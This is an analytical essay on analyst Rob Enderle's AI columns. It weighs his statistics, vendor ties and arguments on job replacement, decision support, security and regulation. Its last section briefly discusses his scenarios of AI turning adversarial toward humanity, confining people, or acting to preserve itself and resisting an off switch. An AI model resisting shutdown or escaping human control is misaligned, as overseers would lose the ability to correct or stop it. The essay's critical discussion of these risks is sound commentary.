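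The number's most likely source is a February 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner, which predicted that through 2022, 85 percent of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. If so, the number was a forecast, not a measurement, and it predates the generative AI that Enderle's readers were thinking of buying.

The other figures come from IBM. According to Enderle, IBM presented a study in January 2024 showing that digital transformations had returned between -5 and 10 percent on investment, when companies had expected 150 percent. He doesn't give its title, and a published study with these numbers is hard to find. In IBM's *Guide to change*, Mackenzie and Hayes say that as many as 70 percent of digital transformations fail, which also suggests poor results but measures the failure rate rather than the return. Enderle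 applied the study's findings on digital transformation to AI by analogy, in a column that recommended IBM's AI.

Better evidence has appeared since. *CEOs say that just a fraction of AI initiatives are actually delivering* (Braun, 2025) reported that only 25 percent of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return, according to IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, McKinsey found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than before.

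These surveys support Enderle's general warning that most buyers would be disappointed for some time, but they don't confirm the 85 percent figure. A project can fall short of its target and still pay for itself. McKinsey also counted companies rather than projects, so one successful project could put a company among the 37 percent even if nine others had failed.

### Where the columns start

Many of Enderle's columns begin with something a vendor has shown him. *How to Pick a Generative AI Partner*, from late summer 2023, opens with a July briefing from Dell on its "impressive new generative AI program", according to BigDATAwire. He was probably referring to the products that Dell (2023) announced on 31 July, which combined computers and software that Dell had tested with Nvidia, along with consultants to help install them.

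So a column on how to choose a supplier started from one supplier's account of what it sold, and Enderle praised the program in his first sentence. Dell is also one of 14 companies listed in the author note that BigDATAwire prints with his columns. The note is out of date, since it includes Credit Suisse First Boston, a name the bank dropped in 2006. The note shows that Enderle had some tie to Dell, but not whether Dell was paying him that summer.

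Enderle was writing columns from vendor events long before he became interested in AI. He wrote at least one for eWeek from Dell's annual analyst event in Chicago, while Michael Dell was still on stage. Analysts have to go to such events to see products early. But the vendor chooses the subject and supplies most of the facts, and companies that don't hold briefings get less attention.

Enderle doesn't always keep praising companies that brief him. In late 2025 he compared Dell unfavourably with Lenovo, whose AI effort he called unifying, and in January 2026 he wrote that Dell had seemed to drift away from the excellence of its hardware. But he made the comparison a week after visiting Lenovo's headquarters. He praised Lenovo's plans again in January, after its show at the Las Vegas Sphere, while dismissing most of the rest of the CES trade fair.

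### What he published in 2026

Early in 2026, Enderle's interest moved from choosing a vendor to working with agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He wrote on TechNewsWorld that people were becoming the average of the five AI agents they delegate their lives to, and that these agents were turning into junior partners at home and at work. The previous autumn, he had described how AI became indispensable in his own work after he received a lawyer's letter he considered misleading and defamatory.

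By that autumn he was also writing for TechSpective, where he still reported from trade shows, including on AMD's data centre hardware at IFA in Berlin. His main proposal on the site was that companies appoint a new executive, the "Chief AI Consequence Officer". He got the idea from a television segment in which the comedian Jon Stewart picked apart a White House summit on AI. Enderle thought the segment had exposed a blind spot in boardrooms everywhere.

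## What dangers does he see in AI, and do his arguments hold?

Most of the dangers Enderle describes come from what companies choose to do with AI. He worries that they will use it to replace employees it could help, and to work faster before they have decided what their goals are. Until 2026, he wrote little about systems that escape human control.

### Helping people or replacing them

Enderle has distinguished between AI that enhances people's work and AI that replaces them since at least *Do We Need to Redefine Ethics for AI?* (2022), which he wrote two months before ChatGPT came out. He argued that only the first would benefit humans in the long term, but he expected replacement to win because it is easier to build. A system that replaces someone only has to copy what that person does, while a system that helps has to suit people who differ in language, skills and interests.

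He also thought critics were wrong to discourage people from working with AI. When an artist won a contest with AI-generated art and students used AI to write papers, critics called both cheating. Enderle compared this with old objections to calculators in schools and pointed out that authors have long used ghostwriters. He argued that if people object to someone who works with AI but accept a machine that works alone, developers will build machines that work alone.

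His main evidence came from self-driving cars. He said Intel had found in tests that controls made passengers more anxious, because they might suddenly have to drive, so cars without controls would sell better. That may be true of cars, but it applies less well to office work, where few people have to take over at a second's notice. Differences between people also proved less of an obstacle than he expected. Chatbots accept ordinary language, and millions of people began using ChatGPT without any training.

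His prediction about driving may still come true. In a later TechNewsWorld column, he wrote that Uber and Lyft seemed to be moving toward replacing their drivers, possibly one of the first large-scale replacements of workers by AI.

### The argument from AGI

By January 2025, Enderle was predicting that AI would replace people on a large scale. In BigDATAwire's *The Coming Catastrophic Failure Of AI In Business*, he wrote that OpenAI had released its "template" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He concluded that mature AGI would replace people, and he expected many of them to end up homeless and unemployable without something like a universal income.

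The definition wasn't new. It comes from OpenAI's charter, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* quoted it in April 2018, almost seven years before Enderle's column, so he was wrong to treat it as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

Enderle also took the words "benefits all of humanity" as the last part of OpenAI's definition of AGI. In the charter, they are part of OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. But a mission is only an aim, so he was right not to find the phrase reassuring.

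Mass replacement doesn't follow from the definition alone. A system that outperforms people at most work could still cost more than they do, or be in short supply. Under the principle of comparative advantage, if there aren't enough machines for everything, it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other work to people, even if the machines would do that better too. But the remaining work might not pay enough to live on. If capable machines become cheap and plentiful, Enderle's conclusion is much harder to avoid. He needed to argue that they will, but he relied on the definition instead.

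OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* predicts the opposite. It expects the human role to become more important as AI improves, since people will set the direction and decide what is worth doing. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view and gives little more support for it than Enderle gives for his. The company has also changed its emphasis since 2018. Its new principles are less about a future AGI and more about present problems, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), though a company's choice of words is weak evidence of how its technology will affect employment.

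Enderle's alternative was to use AI on employees' behalf. It could warn them to retrain before their skills became obsolete, suggest careers that suited them, and take over forms, status reports and code comments. He recalled that Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, used to ask junior employees how they contributed to the company's goals, and penalised their managers if the employees couldn't answer. Enderle thought AI could show people how their work mattered.

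### What the job figures can show

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

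Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that generative AI had made the job market as tough as in a major recession for some recent graduates, especially in computer science. This gives some support to Enderle's fear, but he had imagined displaced employees in conflict with machines. His remedy also misses many of the people affected, because software that helps a company retrain its staff does not help people it never hired.

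The 1.5 million figure depends on projecting the old trend forward, and AI is only one possible reason the trend didn't continue. Many technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Patience (2026), in *AI Isn't Coming for Your Job Yet*, found no economy-wide shock from AI in American, British and European data. Patience blamed most of the weakness on an ordinary hiring slowdown and saw a real effect only at entry level in the most exposed occupations, such as software.

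Companies have also directly blamed AI for a small share of layoffs. American employers announced more than 1.1 million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI will 'result in the great disemboweling of white-collar jobs'* (2026).

Such counts rely on the reasons companies give. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, told VKTR that some companies blame AI for ordinary layoffs because doing so makes them look innovative. Others may have replaced people with AI without saying so, and a count of layoffs can't include jobs that were never filled. So we can't tell how many jobs AI has taken from either the 55,000 cuts or the missing 1.5 million jobs. Nor can we use these figures to settle the AGI argument, which is about machines more capable than the ones companies were using.

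Forecasters generally expect fewer job losses than Enderle fears. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* argues that AI will take over more and more tasks, but that automating a task isn't the same as eliminating a job. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But it also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. That is a good reason to emphasize retraining, as Enderle does, even if the catastrophe he fears never happens.

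He also predicted that companies that replaced people would suffer from falling quality and worsening trouble with employees. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at billion-dollar companies that used AI agents and other automation, and 80 percent had cut staff. Zepeda (2026), in *'AI Won't Take Your Job' and Other Things CEOs Say*, reports that the companies with the deepest cuts had almost the same financial returns as those with the smallest. Enderle could fairly cite this as evidence that replacing people doesn't pay, but not that it leads to disaster, because so far the companies that cut most haven't done clearly worse.

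### Going faster in the wrong direction

*Why the Current Approach for AI Is Excessively Dangerous* (Enderle, 2024) contains Enderle's most developed argument about AI. He starts from the lesson that a company should check its goal before hurrying toward it, which he had also used in his advice on deployment. He learned this from an instructor at IBM while moving from internal audit to competitive intelligence.

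Enderle says every company he worked for got this wrong. He was often responsible for checking the direction, but managers decided before he had submitted his work, or treated his team as a threat because its findings could embarrass them.

He thinks companies are repeating the mistake with AI. They buy it for productivity, which is easier to measure in money than quality, and then it produces errors faster than people can find them. Code worries him most, because an error there can become a security hole. He wants companies to put speed last and begin with decision support, software that helps people choose well. Next they should use AI to improve employees' work before considering agents like Devin, which its maker sells as a software engineer.

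Some of his evidence is weak. He cites a Wall Street Journal comparison that ranked Microsoft's Copilot last, then says this is a particular problem because people use Copilot to write code. But Microsoft sells its general assistant and its programming tool, GitHub Copilot, as separate products, so the assistant's poor result is weak evidence about the programming tool. He also says Tesla caused avoidable deaths by releasing Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, before it was ready, but he gives no figures.

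The worry about code was reasonable. Enderle's later remedy was to have another AI check the work, but formal verification is more dependable where it applies. A person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that the code has certain properties, and a separate program verifies every step. However, a proof covers only the properties someone has written down. It might rule out crashes from memory errors, but it can't show whether anyone needed the program, which was the instructor's point about direction.

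Enderle explains the neglect of decision support with what he calls "Argumentative Theory". In his version, people evolved to fight to appear right, whether or not they are, because those who seemed right got the best mates and the highest positions in the tribe. He concludes that executives resist AI that makes better decisions because it might make them redundant.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning in 2011, argued instead that people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. Mates and rank aren't central to the theory. Enderle also says he first blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and later learned about the theory. But Mercier and Sperber count that bias among the things their theory explains, since someone trying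 to win an argument looks for points that support their own side.

They also found that people judge other people's arguments better than their own, so a group that disagrees openly can correct mistakes its members would make alone. This suggests that AI could argue against a plan and leave managers to respond, which might threaten them less than a machine that gives them the correct decision, as Enderle envisions. Self-interest adequately explains the resistance of executives who fear for their jobs, so a theory of evolution isn't needed.

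His order of priorities raises a bigger difficulty. He doesn't trust AI to write code, yet he wants companies to use it first for their most important decisions. Programmers can test code, and can now sometimes prove things about it, but the flaws in a strategy may take years to appear. His order makes sense if AI supplies evidence and objections and people still decide. If managers just follow its advice, they could make bad decisions with more confidence than before.

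### Secrets and stand-ins

In spring 2023, Enderle discussed three other risks in TechNewsWorld's *3 Big Generative AI Problems Yet To Be Addressed*. One was the load on data centers. He thought running generative AI entirely in data centers would be too expensive and too slow, so phones and PCs would have to do part of the work. This was mainly an engineering problem, and PC makers soon began selling machines that do some of that work, including the Copilot+ PCs.

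Enderle bases his warning about security on his work as an auditor and competitive analyst, which taught him that someone with enough data can estimate what is missing. The number of cars in a company's parking lot roughly shows how many people work there, and its job advertisements hint at future products. He expected large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make such guesses much easier. Some of the material they collect is confidential, but even without a leak, someone could uncover a secret by combining enough harmless facts.

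He warned that employers could use this to find whistleblowers and disloyal staff. The best defence he could think of was to spread false information, which he admitted would also mislead the company's own AI.

He seems to have forgotten this danger by 2025, when he suggested using AI to show managers which employees were making little progress or taking credit for other people's work. A system with enough data to do that could also help find a whistleblower, and he proposes no limit on what it may collect or who may see the results.

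The third risk was to relationships. Enderle expected people to use digital stand-ins in job interviews and on dating apps. The stand-in would never be tired or grumpy, so anyone who got to know it first would be disappointed by the real person and stop trusting them. He suggested that people might learn to behave like their avatars, but doubted they would. This is speculative but quite plausible. It is also one of the few dangers in his columns that doesn't come from an employer or a vendor.

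He did not want AI development to stop. He called it foolish even to suggest a pause, because by then a pause was impossible.

### Who should make the rules?

Enderle supports regulation if the industry guides it. On 29 May 2023, he praised Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), dated four days earlier, in TechNewsWorld's *The Importance of Microsoft's 5-Point Blueprint for Public Governance of AI*. He argued that politicians often don't understand technology they have used for years, and that their regulating AI without guidance would hand the business to China.

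His historical examples don't support this very well. He says that breaking up "the old Shell Oil Company" moved control of oil away from the United States. But the government broke up Standard Oil, not Shell, in 1911, and the United States remained the world's largest oil producer for decades afterwards. He also claims that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, "didn't really fix anything", but he gives no employment figures.

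The measures he endorsed, which Microsoft proposed, are more concrete than his usual advice. Microsoft wanted to build on a risk framework that the government's standards institute had already written. It also wanted safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure. The government would decide which systems need brakes and license the data centers that run those systems. Microsoft's other proposals were a legal framework for AI, access for academics and nonprofits, and partnerships between government and industry. Enderle especially liked the idea of an emergency off switch for a program that has "gone off the rails".

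These are sensible precautions, but he doesn't ask how they would affect Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft runs some of the world's largest data centers, so it could meet a licensing requirement more easily than a small company. Microsoft has also been his client, but the note under this column says only that his firm serves the technology industry.

He has remained wary of restrictions. In autumn 2026 he argued on TechSpective that a legal settlement with Meta would make children less safe by limiting teenagers' use of Facebook. That season he also proposed the role of Chief AI Consequence Officer, to be held by one of a company's own executives.

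### Systems beyond human control

In early 2025 Enderle compared Stargate, a huge data center project, with Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. About a year later he treated the subject more seriously in TechNewsWorld's *4 AI-Driven Outcomes Could Define the Future of Humanity*, where he gave each outcome a likelihood and a date.

| Outcome | What would happen | Likelihood | Timing |
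|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | AI treats humanity as an obstacle or a threat | Low but rising | Late 21st century |
| Overseer | AI confines people for their own good, perhaps in comfort | Moderate | 2060–2080 |
| Merge | People join themselves to machines, for example through brain implants | High | 2040–2070 |
| Partnership | AI does the heavy calculation and people supply purpose and ethics | High, if research on beneficial AI gets priority now | 2030–2050 |

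The Louisiana station News Radio 710 KEEL summarised the same ideas but left out the overseer. It also mentioned an interview in which Enderle warned against building powerful systems without barriers to stop them doing harm.

In his column, Enderle describes how an AI could become an adversary without malice. An AI ordered to protect the environment might conclude that people cause most of the damage and try to get rid of them. This is a version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue what people actually want. Enderle rates the danger low because alignment is the main subject of safety research, but researchers may not solve the problem in time. He also says that Pentagon pressure on Anthropic may be increasing the risk, but he doesn't explain how.

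He states his likelihoods in words, with no method behind them, so nobody could score them later. He also presents the outcomes as alternatives, yet rates two of them high and gives them overlapping dates. The partnership comes first by date, followed by the merge, the overseer and the adversary. He may not have meant this as a sequence, but he never explains what would keep a partnership in 2050 from turning into something worse by 2080.

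To reach the partnership, Enderle asks for as much investment in safety and alignment as in computing power, international rules so that no single company or country controls AGI, and a human "in the loop" of AI systems. This goes further than telling companies to get their priorities right, but he doesn't say who would enforce the rules or what the safety money should buy. He also doesn't return to the off switch he liked in 2023, although he now imagines an AI that acts to preserve itself and so might resist being switched off.

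Keeping a human in the loop is also a weak safeguard against the second outcome he describes. He expects AI to take over logistics, law enforcement and other work of government gradually, and thinks a tired public might welcome its oversight. People in that mood could stay in the loop and still approve whatever the system recommended.
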